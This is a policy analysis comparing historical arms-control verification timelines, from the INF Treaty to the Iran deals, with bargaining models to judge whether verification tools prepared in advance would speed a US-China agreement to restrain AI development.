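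Settling those points before the signing might have saved two months. But inspections would then have been due on 1 May, when the new agency was still rehearsing. To gain those months, the two governments would have needed to have both the terms and the people ready.

Many of the missiles were on allied territory, and *Implementing the INF-Treaty* explains that on-site inspections there also required the host countries' consent. Lajoie was briefing NATO representatives while he was still recruiting, and this work doesn't seem to have delayed the first inspections.

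The On-Site Inspection Agency already existed when the United States and the Soviet Union signed START I in 1991. It grew from 241 people to 517 that year, mainly for a separate treaty on conventional forces in Europe, according to Willford's *A Brief History of the On-Site Inspection Agency* (1997). The two countries held the first exhibition inspections, at which each showed the other its weapons, in September, within two months of signing. The treaty took another three years to come into force.

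The Soviet Union collapsed after the treaty was signed, leaving its long-range nuclear weapons in four countries. The US Senate approved the treaty in October 1992 and the Russian parliament followed in November, about 15 months after the signing. But Russia would not complete ratification until Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine had joined the NPT as states without nuclear weapons. Ukraine was the last to join, on 5 December 1994. This added another 25 months, a delay that inspectors and instruments could not have shortened.

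Verification may have added more delay before the signing than after it. Negotiators took 44 months to turn the summit's instructions into a treaty, and inspection terms were one of many things they argued about. The dates alone are not enough to tell how much of that time better verification tools would have saved.

The Chemical Weapons Convention could enter into force only 180 days after 65 states had ratified it. Hungary became the 65th on 31 October 1996, almost 46 months after the signing. The treaty also could not enter into force within two years of the signing, which gave officials time to prepare a new organisation in The Hague and train its inspectors. States took so long to ratify that this two-year minimum made no difference. Had they ratified quickly, it would have been the main cause of delay, and a ready-made inspectorate could have made it unnecessary.

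**NPT safeguards.** The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) had been inspecting reactors since the early 1960s, so it had trained people and methods before the NPT existed. But the treaty left the terms of inspection to separate agreements between the IAEA and each country. A committee started drafting a model agreement in June 1970, three months after the NPT came into force, and the IAEA's board approved the result in April 1971. The first agreement, with Finland, took effect in February 1972.

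Industrial countries such as West Germany and Japan worried that inspectors would learn commercial secrets and that their nuclear industries would face burdens their competitors did not. The inspection agreement covering West Germany and the other states without nuclear weapons in Euratom, the European nuclear community, didn't come into force until February 1977. Having inspectors in place did little to speed up the agreement, because the dispute was over what they could see.

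These histories suggest a rough upper limit on how much time ready-made verification could have saved between signing and first inspection. The estimate assumes that all the tools, staff and detailed rules existed on the day of signing, and that ratification would have taken just as long.

| Treaty | Months from signing to first inspection | Most that readiness could have saved | What took the rest |
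|---|---|---|---|
| INF Treaty | 7 | 3 | Approval by the two legislatures |
| START I | 43 | 3 | American and Russian approval (15), then waiting for other former Soviet states (25) |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | 53 | 7 | Collecting 65 ratifications (46) |
| NPT safeguards | 43 | 23 | Collecting enough ratifications (20) |

Equipment accounts for little of the time that could have been saved. Missing rules account for almost all of the NPT figure, which is the largest, and for about two of the three months for the INF Treaty. A draft inspection agreement that both sides had already argued over would probably have helped more than better instruments. The limits on time saved could still be too low if proven tools would have reassured hesitant legislators.

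### If leaders skip ratification

A restraint deal between two governments need not wait for 65 countries to ratify it, and the Scramble's emergency deal would rest mainly on executive action. Without the slowest steps in the table, the likely bottleneck is setting up the inspectorate. The INF inspectorate took more than five months to get from the task force's first guidelines to the end of most of the practice inspections, even though it could draw on the Pentagon's linguists, missile officers and former attachés in Moscow. The Scramble's interim deal would last about three months, so without advance preparation it could expire before a comparable inspectorate was ready.

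The treaty on conventional forces in Europe shows how governments can use trained inspectors before a treaty formally takes effect. Twenty-two countries signed it in November 1990. Starting in May 1991, the American inspection agency ran about 100 practice inspections over the next year or so. The parties agreed to apply the treaty provisionally from 17 July 1992, and American inspectors were at a Russian site two days later, almost four months before the treaty formally took effect. The agency could respond that quickly because it had already trained for these inspections.

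Even a delay as short as the INF Treaty's would be damaging in a fast race. In Gan's example, a pause is worth keeping for just under 19 months. If it began at signing, a seven-month wait for inspectors would use up more than a third of that time. The waits for the other three treaties would be longer than the pause itself.

### Treaties that never reached inspection

Four cases are too few to support an average, and each had its own causes of delay, the most important being the break-up of the Soviet Union. The four also did not all start from nothing, since START I and the NPT inherited inspectors. Deals such as New START and the agreements on Syria's chemical weapons and Iran's nuclear programme are a better test of what preparation achieves, because they could rely much more on existing capacity.

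A more serious problem is that all four negotiations ended in a signed treaty. Reagan insisted throughout the INF negotiations that having no treaty would be better than having one that nobody could effectively verify, according to a Reagan Library statement (1988). If other leaders felt the same, the deals that suffered most from poor verification were never signed, so a comparison of signed treaties leaves them out. For example, the 1963 talks on a complete nuclear test ban stalled over the number of inspections.

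In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which limited the size of underground nuclear tests, but American officials doubted that they could measure Soviet explosions accurately enough to verify compliance. The two countries signed a new verification protocol in June 1990, and the treaty came into force six months later, more than 16 years after it was first signed. Opponents of test limits had their own reasons for calling the treaty unverifiable, so better instruments might not have prevented the whole delay. But if they had prevented even a quarter of it, the time saved would have been longer than the wait for START I.

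## Whether verification built in advance sped up past deals

The long wait for the Threshold Test Ban Treaty suggests that weak verification can delay a deal, but it doesn't show that strong verification speeds one up. Several other deals relied on inspectors, satellites or rules that already existed. Comparing them with the INF Treaty, whose inspectorate started almost from nothing, gives a rough test of whether preparing verification in advance saves time.

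| Deal | Agreement | Limits in effect, with checks under way | Wait | Verification in place beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INF Treaty | 8 December 1987 | 1 July 1988 | 7 months | Almost none |
| Partial nuclear test ban | 5 August 1963 | 10 October 1963 | 66 days | Each side's own detectors |
| SALT I limits on missile launchers | 26 May 1972 | 3 October 1972 | 4 months | Each side's own satellites |
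| New START | 8 April 2010 | April 2011 | 12 months | Inspectors and rules from START I |
| Syria's chemical weapons | 14 September 2013 | 1 October 2013 | 17 days | An international inspectorate |
| Interim deal with Iran | 24 November 2013 | 20 January 2014 | 57 days | International inspectors already in Iran |
| Full deal with Iran | 14 July 2015 | 16 January 2016 | 6 months | The same inspectors |

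New START had experienced inspectors and a tested rulebook but took longer than the INF Treaty. The two fastest starts had ready inspectors and also needed no legislative vote, so the dates alone can't show which mattered more.

### Syria and Iran

In August 2013, a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people. About three weeks later, the United States and Russia agreed on a framework for destroying Syria's chemical weapons. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, the inspectorate set up under the Chemical Weapons Convention, approved a timetable on 27 September. The UN Security Council endorsed it the same day, and an advance team reached Damascus four days later.

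The INF Treaty's inspectorate is a better comparison for Syria than the Chemical Weapons Convention's own, because most of the convention's wait for inspections went to ratifications that Syria could skip. The INF inspectorate took more than five months to set up. A new one for Syria would probably have needed at least as long, so existing capacity may have saved about five months. Readiness does seem to have caused the speed in this case, since Washington and Moscow picked chemical weapons because they had just been used, and inspectors happened to be available.

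A transportable plant for neutralising chemical agents fits the case for building early almost exactly. American military engineers began work on it in early 2013, months before there was a deal to destroy Syria's chemical weapons. When Albania refused to host the destruction of the most dangerous chemicals, the United States put two of these plants on a ship and neutralised the chemicals at sea in the summer of 2014.

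The inspectors visited 21 of Syria's 23 declared sites within a month, and the last declared chemicals left the country in June 2014. But international investigators concluded that the Syrian government had used sarin again in April 2017. Having inspectors ready had not solved the problem of undeclared stocks, which would also be the hardest part of counting AI chips.

The IAEA was already inspecting Iran's two enrichment plants when Iran and six world powers reached an interim deal in November 2013. Iran agreed to stop enriching uranium above 5 per cent and to give inspectors daily access to both plants, and the powers eased some sanctions in return. Even with inspectors in the country, the deal took eight weeks to start, mostly because negotiators were still settling how to carry it out. They finished on 12 January 2014.

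Tighter sanctions and the election of a new Iranian president, Hassan Rouhani, in June 2013 explain the deal's timing better than the presence of inspectors, who had been in Iran through a decade of failed talks. The negotiators also chose limits that the IAEA already knew how to measure, and put off the harder question of whether Iran had once worked on a nuclear weapon.

The interim deal's main achievement was to give the two sides time to negotiate the full agreement, which took another 20 months. The interim deal was supposed to last six months, but they kept extending it. The Scramble's three-month AI deal would also have to give negotiators time, and the Iranian case suggests that leaders will renew a temporary deal if inspectors can show that the parties are complying.

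The full 2015 deal with Iran took six months to come into effect. The US Congress had time to review it, and Iran first had to remove about two-thirds of its centrifuges and ship out most of its enriched uranium. Inspectors then repeatedly reported that Iran was complying, but the United States left the deal in May 2018.

### Inspectors waiting for a vote

When START I expired on 5 December 2009 and the American monitors at Votkinsk went home, the United States and Russia were already negotiating New START, which reused much of the older treaty's system of inspections, data exchanges and notifications. They signed it about a year after their presidents had ordered the talks, whereas START I had taken 44 months from summit to signing.

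Familiar methods probably account for some of the difference, but New START also made less ambitious changes, and the two governments were on better terms. Even with their experience of verification, they argued over how much missile flight-test data to share. That dispute and another over missile defence helped push the talks past START I's expiry.

The Senate approved the treaty in December 2010, after the Obama administration promised large sums to modernise American nuclear weapons. The Russian parliament approved it in January. The treaty took force in February, and inspections could begin 60 days later. By then, neither country had been able to inspect the other's missile bases for 16 months, although both had people who knew how. The treaty on conventional forces in Europe had mostly avoided such a gap because its members applied it before it formally took force. An AI deal would need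 a similar arrangement, or its inspectors might be ready long before they were allowed to start.

### Limits chosen to fit the tools

American satellites began photographing Soviet missile sites in 1960, but the SALT I talks didn't open until November 1969 and then took 30 months. The satellites mainly affected what the two sides agreed to limit. The agreement capped launchers but not the number of warheads on each missile, which no satellite could see. Both countries then fitted more warheads to their missiles.

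The two governments also promised not to interfere with each other's satellites or deliberately hide launchers from them. An AI deal could include similar promises about data centres with almost no extra effort.

Monitoring that needs no permission can also start without a ratified treaty. The follow-up treaty, SALT II, never entered into force, but both sides complied with it until 1986, according to the US Department of Defense. During that time, satellites let each side see roughly what the other was doing.

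The 1963 test ban is the clearest case of governments limiting a deal to what they could check. They had been trying to ban all nuclear tests since 1958, and the obstacle was telling small underground explosions from earthquakes. *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003) traces how many inspections Washington wanted on Soviet territory each year. The usual figure in the early 1960s was 20, meant to sample one in five unidentified tremors. It later fell to between eight and ten, and Kennedy was willing to consider six or even five. By early 1963 the formal American demand was seven, while Moscow offered two or three.

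If the Soviet Union had hidden five tests among 100 unidentified tremors, and inspectors had chosen which tremors to visit at random, 20 inspections would have had a 68 per cent chance of finding at least one test, seven a 31 per cent chance, and three a 14 per cent chance. Real inspectors would have done better by going to the most suspicious tremors first.

Research helped reduce the number of inspections the United States demanded. In September 1959 the Defense Department had started Project Vela, a programme to improve the detection of foreign nuclear explosions. Its early results, in 1962, suggested that American planners had overestimated how many Soviet earthquakes could be mistaken for explosions. The gap between the two sides shrank from 17 inspections a year to perhaps two or three, but it never closed. Better seismology could reduce the number of inspections, but it couldn't remove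 Khrushchev's dislike of having any inspectors at all. If Moscow had let them in, he wrote in his memoirs, "they would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position".

In July 1963 Khrushchev withdrew the offer of inspections and accepted a ban on tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. Leaving out underground tests removed the need for inspectors, and negotiators in Moscow finished the treaty in 12 days, according to the JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*.

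Existing detectors alone don't explain this speed. Burr and Montford show that the United States had already proposed a limited ban in 1959, 1961 and 1962, so a deal that both sides could check without inspectors had been available for four years, but Moscow hadn't wanted it. The narrower treaty ended the two superpowers' atmospheric tests and so reduced fallout, but it made underground testing routine and the arms race continued. A limit on large AI data centres might likewise push research into smaller ones.

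### What Project Vela bought

IFP wants DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, to run a verification programme for AI, and cites Vela as the precedent. It describes Vela as a project to verify compliance with the 1963 treaty. Vela is a better precedent than that description suggests, because it began four years before the treaty.

However, the first pair of satellites went up on 16 October 1963, six days after the treaty took effect, according to Sandia Lab News' *Happy 60th birthday to Vela, watchman for nuclear detonations* (2023). Their main purpose was to find out whether satellites could detect nuclear explosions in space. The two powers had therefore banned tests in space before either knew how well the American satellites would work.

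Vela probably helped more with domestic politics. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, whose opposition could have defeated the treaty in the Senate, made better national monitoring one of their conditions for supporting it, and the administration could offer them a programme that was already running. This is a more modest benefit than making a deal possible, but the INF Treaty's two-month delay in the Senate shows that it can still matter.

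Seismic monitoring of nuclear tests was expensive to develop. The National Research Council's *Research Required to Support Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty Monitoring* (1997) puts American spending on this research at $202 million before 1970, not adjusted for inflation. The money paid for large arrays of seismometers, including one in Norway, which the United States used to monitor Soviet tests. Governments were still using what they had learned from the arrays when they finally negotiated a complete test ban in the 1990s.

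### A working network for a treaty not in force

Most of that later preparation was international. In 1973 two Swedish researchers, Ola Dahlman and Hans Israelsson, concluded that occasional meetings of seismologists would achieve nothing. They wanted a permanent group with a mandate from governments, and the disarmament conference in Geneva created one on 22 July 1976. *The GSE Story* (Console, 2025) describes the work of this Group of Scientific Experts over the next 20 years. The group's members included Console and experts from the United States, the Soviet Union and both their alliances.

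At first, analysts read the seismograms by eye and sent the measurements by telex over circuits belonging to the world's weather services. The group ran a global trial of this system in 1984. By its second trial, in 1991, stations could send full recordings by satellite, and experimental data centres in Canberra, Moscow, Stockholm and the Washington area analysed them. The third trial began in January 1995, while treaty talks were under way, and eventually involved more than 50 countries. The trial's prototype data centre ran for five years and then handed its software to the treaty's permanent data centre.

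Negotiations on the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty began in January 1994. Under their mandate, the diplomats had to take the group's work into account. Ringdal, Mykkeltveit and Kværna write in *NORSAR and the Nuclear Test Ban* that the diplomats drew on it heavily, but all three worked for the Norwegian institute that took part in the group, so they may overrate the group's importance. By the end of the 1995 session, the diplomats had largely agreed on the monitoring system, including where to put the stations. The rest of the draft still had more than 1,200 disputed passages, according to the Acronym Institute.

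This looks like good evidence that preparation saves time, but it is weakened by the fact that the diplomats also agreed on stations to detect radioactive particles and underwater sound, which the group had not spent two decades testing. The seismic network may have served as a model for the others. If so, they drew on its way of organising the work and on people who already knew one another, more than on any particular instrument.

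The preparation did not determine when the talks took place either. The Soviet Union had stopped nuclear testing after October 1990 and the United States after 1992. Ringdal and colleagues write of a "window of political opportunity", which opened years after the experts were ready to help.

Verification didn't solve the treaty's other problems. The Geneva conference required consensus and failed to reach it in August 1996, so supporters took the text to the UN General Assembly, as IPPNW's *30 years later* (2026) recounts. The Assembly adopted it on 10 September by 158 votes to 3, but the treaty can take force only after 44 named countries ratify it. The US Senate rejected it in 1999, when the monitoring network was still mostly a plan and the preparatory commission had not yet certified any stations.

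That excuse has since disappeared. The commission had certified 303 of the planned 337 facilities by November 2021, and the network detected all six of North Korea's tests between 2006 and 2017. But the treaty still isn't in force thirty years after it was signed. The Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Testing and Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty (CTBT) Timeline* counted 178 ratifications before Tonga added another in 2026. The United States and China haven't ratified, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023.

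The network also has to be paid for every year. In August 2026, The Brussels Times' *EU urges nuclear ban treaty ratifications as financial pressure mounts on inspections* (2026) reported that funding problems were threatening it. Governments that built AI verification early would likewise have to keep maintaining it, and replacing it as chips changed, for as long as leaders hesitated. Preparation would therefore be a continuing expense, not the single payment that the comparison with a financial option suggests.

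### What rivals gained by testing together

The test-ban talks had begun with a joint study in the summer of 1958, when experts from both sides of the Cold War met in Geneva and concluded that 170 monitoring posts could detect 90 per cent of underground explosions of five kilotons or more. The day after they finished, Eisenhower offered to stop testing for a year if Moscow did too. The resulting halt lasted almost three years, although nobody ever built the posts. It ended when the Soviet Union openly resumed testing in September 1961.

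The shared finding of the Geneva study had moved the talks forward within a day, but American scientists soon produced new data suggesting that the experts had been too optimistic. Washington tried to reopen the question in late 1959, which deepened the disagreement. The new data helped to stall the talks, and later turned out to be misleading.

The Threshold Test Ban Treaty had a similar problem. Negotiators drafted it in Moscow in five weeks in 1974. In *The Threshold Test Ban Treaty*, Ifft, who was deputy head of the American team, remembers scientists from both countries arguing at a blackboard during formal meetings. The treaty limited underground weapons tests to 150 kilotons. The negotiators also had to deal with "peaceful" nuclear explosions, which the Soviet Union used for jobs such as putting out oil-well fires. Nobody could verify the purpose of an explosion, so a companion treaty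 classified explosions by location. Any explosion at a declared weapons site counted as a weapons test, and any explosion elsewhere counted as peaceful and came under separate inspections.

Negotiators of an AI deal could borrow this rule by treating every job in certain clusters as training and allowing only slow connections between servers elsewhere. No one would then have to determine what each job was for.

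The treaty's weak point was measuring the size of Soviet tests. After the Cold War, researchers compared the Norwegian array's recordings with official test records and found that it had detected every test, according to PRIO, a peace research institute in Oslo. But estimating an explosion's size from a distant tremor requires knowledge of the local rock. The negotiators had agreed that the two countries would exchange geological data and the sizes of past tests only after both had ratified the treaty. Ratification then stalled in Washington, partly over claims that Soviet tests were too large, which American scientists couldn't disprove without that information.

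British seismologists made more allowance than the Americans for the hard rock under the Soviet test site, and so estimated smaller explosions. Years later, experts accepted that the British figures were more accurate. The American method made the Soviet Union look more like a cheat than it was. More money for American seismometers would not have corrected the error, because the correction required information only Moscow had.

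Both governments said in 1976 that they would respect the limit anyway, and they went 14 years without the agreed checks. Progress toward those checks began in 1986, when Reagan offered to work on verifying the old treaty instead of the complete test ban that Gorbachev wanted. In December 1987 the two governments agreed on the Joint Verification Experiment, in which each country would measure a nuclear explosion at the other's test site.

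The first explosion took place in Nevada on 17 August 1988 and the second at Semipalatinsk, in Kazakhstan, on 14 September. The American method used a cable in a hole drilled near the bomb. The shock wave crushed the cable as it travelled, and the wave's speed showed the explosion's size. Both teams brought their own equipment to both sites, so neither had to trust the other's instruments, and each could compare its results with the other's for the same explosion. The results helped lead to the 1990 protocol that finally brought the treaty into force.

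Viktor Mikhailov, who led the Soviet technical team in Nevada, thought the main result was personal contact with American nuclear physicists, according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Joint Verification Experiment*. People who have worked together will find it easier to sort out a false alarm. But the experiment was possible only because Gorbachev had become much more open to inspection, and a treaty still didn't enter into force until 27 months after its second explosion. By then testing was nearly over. Soviet and Russian teams monitored two American tests under the new rules, and the Americans never monitored any Soviet or Russian tests.

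An AI version of the 1988 experiment would be far easier to arrange than a nuclear explosion. Each country could run a training job of known size on a small cluster while both countries measured it with their own power meters and network taps. The job could be invented for the exercise, so it would expose no company's secrets. Both governments would get the same evidence of how far off each instrument was, but, as in 1988, they would learn little about hidden sites.

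Daley thinks the Group of Scientific Experts shows that joint technical testing can come before political agreement, but that two decades is too long for AI. Daley suggests short cycles of tests, which could begin as parallel national exercises or as unofficial tests. Unofficial testing has a precedent. In 1986, two years before the official experiment, a private American environmental group set up seismometers near the Soviet test site by arrangement with the Soviet Academy of Sciences.

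## Which side gains from delaying talks

Two governments can use joint tests to learn how well their verification instruments work. But a government that expects to be stronger next year may still prefer to delay talks until then.

The standard theory of who benefits from waiting comes from Rubinstein (1982), in *Perfect Equilibrium in a Bargaining Model*. Two players take turns proposing how to divide a pie. Whenever one refuses an offer they go on to another round, by which time the pie is worth less to both. Let *d*₁ be the fraction of its present value that a slice keeps for the first proposer if it arrives one round later, and *d*₂ the same fraction for the other player. Only one division leaves neither player with a reason to hold out at any stage, and it gives the first proposer

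(1 − *d*₂)/(1 − *d*₁*d*₂).

If both fractions are 0.9, the first proposer gets 53 per cent, a small advantage from going first. If the first proposer is more patient, with a fraction of 0.95 to the other player's 0.9, it gets 69 per cent. With the fractions reversed, it gets 34 per cent. Rubinstein also considered players who each lose a fixed amount per round. If the first proposer loses less per round than the other player, it gets the whole pie, however small the difference.

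On this theory, the government that fears the race more gets worse terms, because each month without a deal hurts it more. In Rubinstein's model, though, both players agree in the first round, because they can work out what would happen if they waited.

Negotiations often take years, and one reason may be that the parties can keep taking other actions while they disagree. In *Perfect Equilibria in a Negotiation Model*, Busch and Wen (1995) let the players' payoffs during each round without a deal depend on how they act towards each other. Delay is then possible even between fully rational players who know everything about each other. Rival AI powers keep training models and installing chips while they talk, which changes the positions they are bargaining over.

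### When the positions move

Suppose a deal freezes both sides' positions on the day checking starts, and the leader's share is 50 per cent plus 2 points for each month of its lead. The lead is now eight months. With ready tools checking can start after three months, and without them after 24. (These numbers are invented, like those in the 100-point illustration, but the two examples are separate.)

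| What happens to the lead | Leader's share if checking starts in month 3 | Leader's share if checking starts in month 24 |
|---|---|---|
| Shrinks by a quarter of a month each month | 64.5% | 54% |
| Stays at eight months | 66% | 66% |
| Grows by a quarter of a month each month | 67.5% | 78% |

Ready-made verification tools are worth 10.5 points to whichever side is losing ground, whether that is a leader whose lead is shrinking or a follower falling further behind. The side gaining ground would do better if the tools took longer to develop. It therefore has less reason to help build them, and a government can slow a joint programme just by taking months to approve each device.

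Negotiators could weaken the incentive to delay by basing chip quotas on a count from before the talks began. Chips installed after that count would have to stay switched off. But the quotas would not undo what each side's researchers had learned in the meantime.

Waiting is less attractive if the race might end in a disaster for both. Let *h* be the monthly chance of a catastrophe that leaves both sides with nothing, and suppose a deal removes that risk. A leader that is pulling away compares 67.5 points in month 3 with 78 points in month 24, and it reaches month 24 only if nothing goes wrong in the intervening 21 months. It prefers to wait if

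78 × (1 − *h*)²¹ > 67.5,

which holds only if *h* is below about 0.7 per cent. A follower that is catching up compares 35.5 points with 46, and prefers to wait if *h* is below about 1.2 per cent. Both would gain 10.5 points by waiting, but the follower has less to lose in a catastrophe, so it will tolerate more risk. If a deal only halved the risk, both limits would be about twice as high.

Ready-made verification tools allow an early start but don't force one. A leader that is pulling away adds half a point to its share each month. If it could choose when to start, it would wait as long as that gain exceeded the expected monthly loss from the risk to its whole share. At a risk of 0.7 per cent a month, it would start in about month 11.

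For comparison, Gan uses the AI Futures Project's estimate of a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe in an 18-month race. The race begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Three-quarters of the danger falls in the last three months, but the risk before then still averages about 2.3 per cent a month, enough to make either side want an early deal. Gan's lower estimate for the whole race is 25 per cent. If that danger were spread in the same way, it would average about 0.5 per cent a month for the first 15 months and about 7 per cent a month for the last three. The side gaining ground would therefore stall for most of the race, and by the time it wanted a deal it would have three months left to arrange one.

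The example also treats every month of lead as equally valuable, which is doubtful if progress accelerates. In Gan's equations, a six-month lead covers about a tenth of the distance between the two milestones when the leader is six months into the race, and about seven-tenths when the leader reaches the end. Even if the lead had shrunk to three months by the end, it would cover half the distance. So a leader's advantage in capability could grow even as its lead in months shrinks, which would give it a reason to wait.

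### Who is gaining ground in 2026

Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months. For example, DeepSeek-V3.2 came out in December 2025 and scored slightly below o3, which OpenAI had released that April. In April 2026, CAISI estimated that a later Chinese model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, was about eight months behind.

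Several measures then suggested that China was catching up:

- The UK AI Security Institute, quoted by Clark (2026), in *Import AI 465*, found that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, were four to seven months behind closed ones in cyber skills. Through most of 2025 they had been six to ten months behind. The two models it named are Chinese.
- Bloomberg Intelligence put the performance gap at 6 per cent in June, down from 9 per cent in May and an average of 10 to 15 per cent over the previous year, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026).
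- By October the state newspaper's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (China Daily, 2026) gave a figure of about 3 per cent.

When Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July, Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) suggested that the six-to-12-month lead American officials had relied on might have disappeared. Kimi K3 had placed above Anthropic's Opus 4.8 in one popular ranking of text models. But British and American government testers found it significantly worse than the latest frontier models at cyber tasks (*Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026).

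The outlook changed again in late November, when Ahmed (2026) warned in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Chinese models could end up as much as nine months behind because of export controls, still-maturing domestic chip systems and a crackdown on distillation.

These figures are too rough to show which side is gaining. Percentages are especially hard to interpret, because two models that both score near the top of a test will be only a few per cent apart even if one is a year ahead. Estimates in months depend on which models are compared. The blogger scaling01 explains in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that companies release models at intervals, so an analyst has to decide whether to compare a Chinese model with the American one just above it, the one just below it, or a smooth line through them all. The UK institute placed DeepSeek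 V4 Pro between GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, which came out more than three months apart. If the lead changes by a quarter of a month each month, it would take over a year for the change to exceed that uncertainty.

The trend in the institute's cyber figures is about the size assumed in the example. The midpoint of its range fell from eight months to five and a half over about a year, or roughly a fifth of a month each month. But the figures compare open models with closed ones in a single field, and they leave out models that American companies have built but not released.

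The gap in compute may be moving in the opposite direction. By IFP's figures, the United States and its allies have a much larger lead over China in making AI chips than American companies have over Chinese companies in available computing power. If Chinese companies could use only chips made in China, the compute gap would therefore tend to widen as new chips replaced old ones. So Washington has some reason to think it would gain from delay if it enforces the controls IFP recommends. If it doesn't enforce them, Beijing has some reason to think delay would favor China.

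A deal is hardest to reach when both governments think they are gaining. In the example, a leader that expected its lead to grow would count on 78 points in month 24, and a follower that expected the lead to shrink would count on 46, for a total of 124 points when only 100 are available. If checking could start in month 3, they would count on 67.5 and 35.5, or 103 in total, which leaves a much smaller disagreement to settle. Having the tools ready leaves less time for the two forecasts to diverge, although it doesn't show which government is right about the trend.

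Rivals could also get around the disagreement by making the terms depend on what happens. IFP suggests that people who disagree about how much automated research will speed up AI could still agree on thresholds that would trigger pacing, because those who expect no acceleration would think the rule will never apply. A cap that adjusts to the balance of power would work in a similar way, but the rivals would first have to agree on how to measure the lead.

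Two years may in any case be too long to wait. According to IFP, leaders at OpenAI and Anthropic expect AI research to be fully automated by 2028. If they are right, verification tools finished two years from now would arrive around the time the race was being decided.

### Excuses for waiting

A government that prefers to wait will rarely admit it. As long as limits on AI can't be verified, it can claim that it would accept them if they could be, and nobody can prove otherwise. Once a working verification method exists, the government has to agree or find another reason to refuse.

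American officials seem to have used doubts about monitoring as an excuse during the Cold War. Fearon (1998) writes in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* that military objections about monitoring in the SALT I talks were often "acceptable cover for not liking the terms of the deal". The objections didn't stop the two sides from eventually signing an agreement, which satellites could monitor well enough.

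A government can also stall by proposing inspections that it expects its rival to refuse. In 1955 President Eisenhower offered the Soviet Union "Open Skies", under which each country could photograph the other from the air. Secretary of State John Foster Dulles supported the offer, but according to Fearon he saw it mainly as a way to relieve public and allied pressure for arms control while the United States pursued an arms race that was going well. In a memo that June, Dulles argued that the Soviet economy could not keep up indefinitely, and called America's greater military potential "a power which should not be cheaply relinquished".

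A check the rival is willing to accept would expose an offer like that. Ready-made tools by themselves would not, because the offer already comes with a method of verification. This is another reason to discuss the tools with Beijing early. If Washington designed them alone, China could reject them as spying equipment, and outsiders would have trouble telling whether China was stalling or had a fair complaint.

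**Multiple-warhead missiles.** When the SALT I talks opened, the United States had been flight-testing missiles whose warheads could each hit a separate target for more than a year, and the Soviet Union had not yet tested one. In April 1970 the American delegation offered to ban the testing and deployment of such missiles, but only with on-site inspections, which Moscow was sure to refuse. Moscow offered to ban production and deployment but not tests. Washington could not accept this because testing would have let the Soviet Union catch up on the technology, and the United States could not have checked the production ban from outside the country.

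Existing monitoring could probably have verified a ban on flight tests alone. Such tests are visible from outside a country, and neither government would have relied on a complicated new weapon it had never flown. But the Pentagon wanted the missiles, partly to overwhelm any Soviet missile defences. The United States began deploying them in 1970, and SALT I did not limit them.

The American lead in multiple-warhead missiles lasted about five years. The Soviet Union tested its own in 1973 and was deploying them by the middle of the decade. Soviet missiles were larger and could carry more warheads, so American officials worried for the rest of the 1970s that a first strike might destroy their land-based missiles. Henry Kissinger, who had run much of the policy, said in 1974 that he wished he had thought harder about the consequences. Washington had bargained as if its lead would last. Better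 verification would have removed an excuse from the 1970 talks, but it would not have corrected that misjudgement.

In June 1946 the American financier Bernard Baruch proposed to the United Nations that an international authority control all dangerous nuclear work, with inspectors everywhere and no veto over punishments. Under the Baruch Plan, the United States would give up its bombs only after the controls were working. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed that countries ban and destroy nuclear weapons first and discuss controls afterwards.

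The Soviet Union was then behind but catching up fast. It already had a secret bomb programme, and it tested its first weapon in August 1949. An inspectorate ready in 1946 would have frozen both countries' positions while only the United States had bombs and knew how to make more, so it would have helped the United States, which was about to lose its monopoly. Moscow also refused because it expected the United States and its friends to dominate the new authority, and because it did not want foreigners travelling around the country.

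This case also shows that a government may lose little by being seen to refuse a deal. In December 1946 the UN commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. Moscow was publicly isolated, but it held its position and had the bomb less than three years later. Being seen to refuse puts the most pressure on a government that depends on voters, legislators or allies who want a deal. In an AI negotiation, it might therefore put more pressure on Washington than on Beijing.

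### Why a deal that will last can take longer to reach

Ready-made verification can shorten the wait for a deal, but Fearon gives a reason why it could also lengthen it. If both sides expect to live with a deal's terms for decades, it may be worth holding out for years to improve them.

In Fearon's model, two states first bargain over which of two deals to adopt and then decide, month after month, whether to keep it. The first state prefers deal *x* and the second prefers deal *y*. Each holds out in the hope that the other will give way, and both bear the cost of having no agreement meanwhile. Monitoring enters through the time it takes to detect and answer a violation. If that time is too long, neither deal would survive, so the states have nothing to bargain over seriously. If it is short enough for both deals to hold, and neither state concedes at once, the average time to agreement is

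(*x* − *y*) / (*r*[1 + *c*₁ + *c*₂ − (*x* − *y*)]).

The difference *x* − *y* is the amount in dispute, and *r* is the rate at which the states discount the future. The term 1 + *c*₁ + *c*₂ is their total gain from cooperating, which in the 100-point illustration is the 25 points that racing wastes. States that care more about the future have a smaller *r* and hold out longer.

Better detection makes more lopsided deals enforceable, and this gives them more to fight over. Suppose the two AI powers discount the future by 10 per cent a year, and each insists on the best deal for itself that would still hold:

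| Chance of timely detection (*q*) | Deals that hold | Points in dispute | Average time to agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 57 to 58 | 1 | 5 months |
| 0.8 | 53 to 62 | 9 | 5.6 years |
| 0.9 | 49 to 66 | 17 | 21 years |

At a *q* of 0.9, the side that gives way is only 4 points better off than if it had kept racing, so it has little reason to hurry. An AI race would not stay unchanged through 21 years of talks, and at a discount rate of 50 per cent the waits would be only a fifth as long. The table also assumes that the two sides cannot compromise. In practice they could settle near 57, and in theory they would usually do so at once if each knew how much the other wanted a deal.

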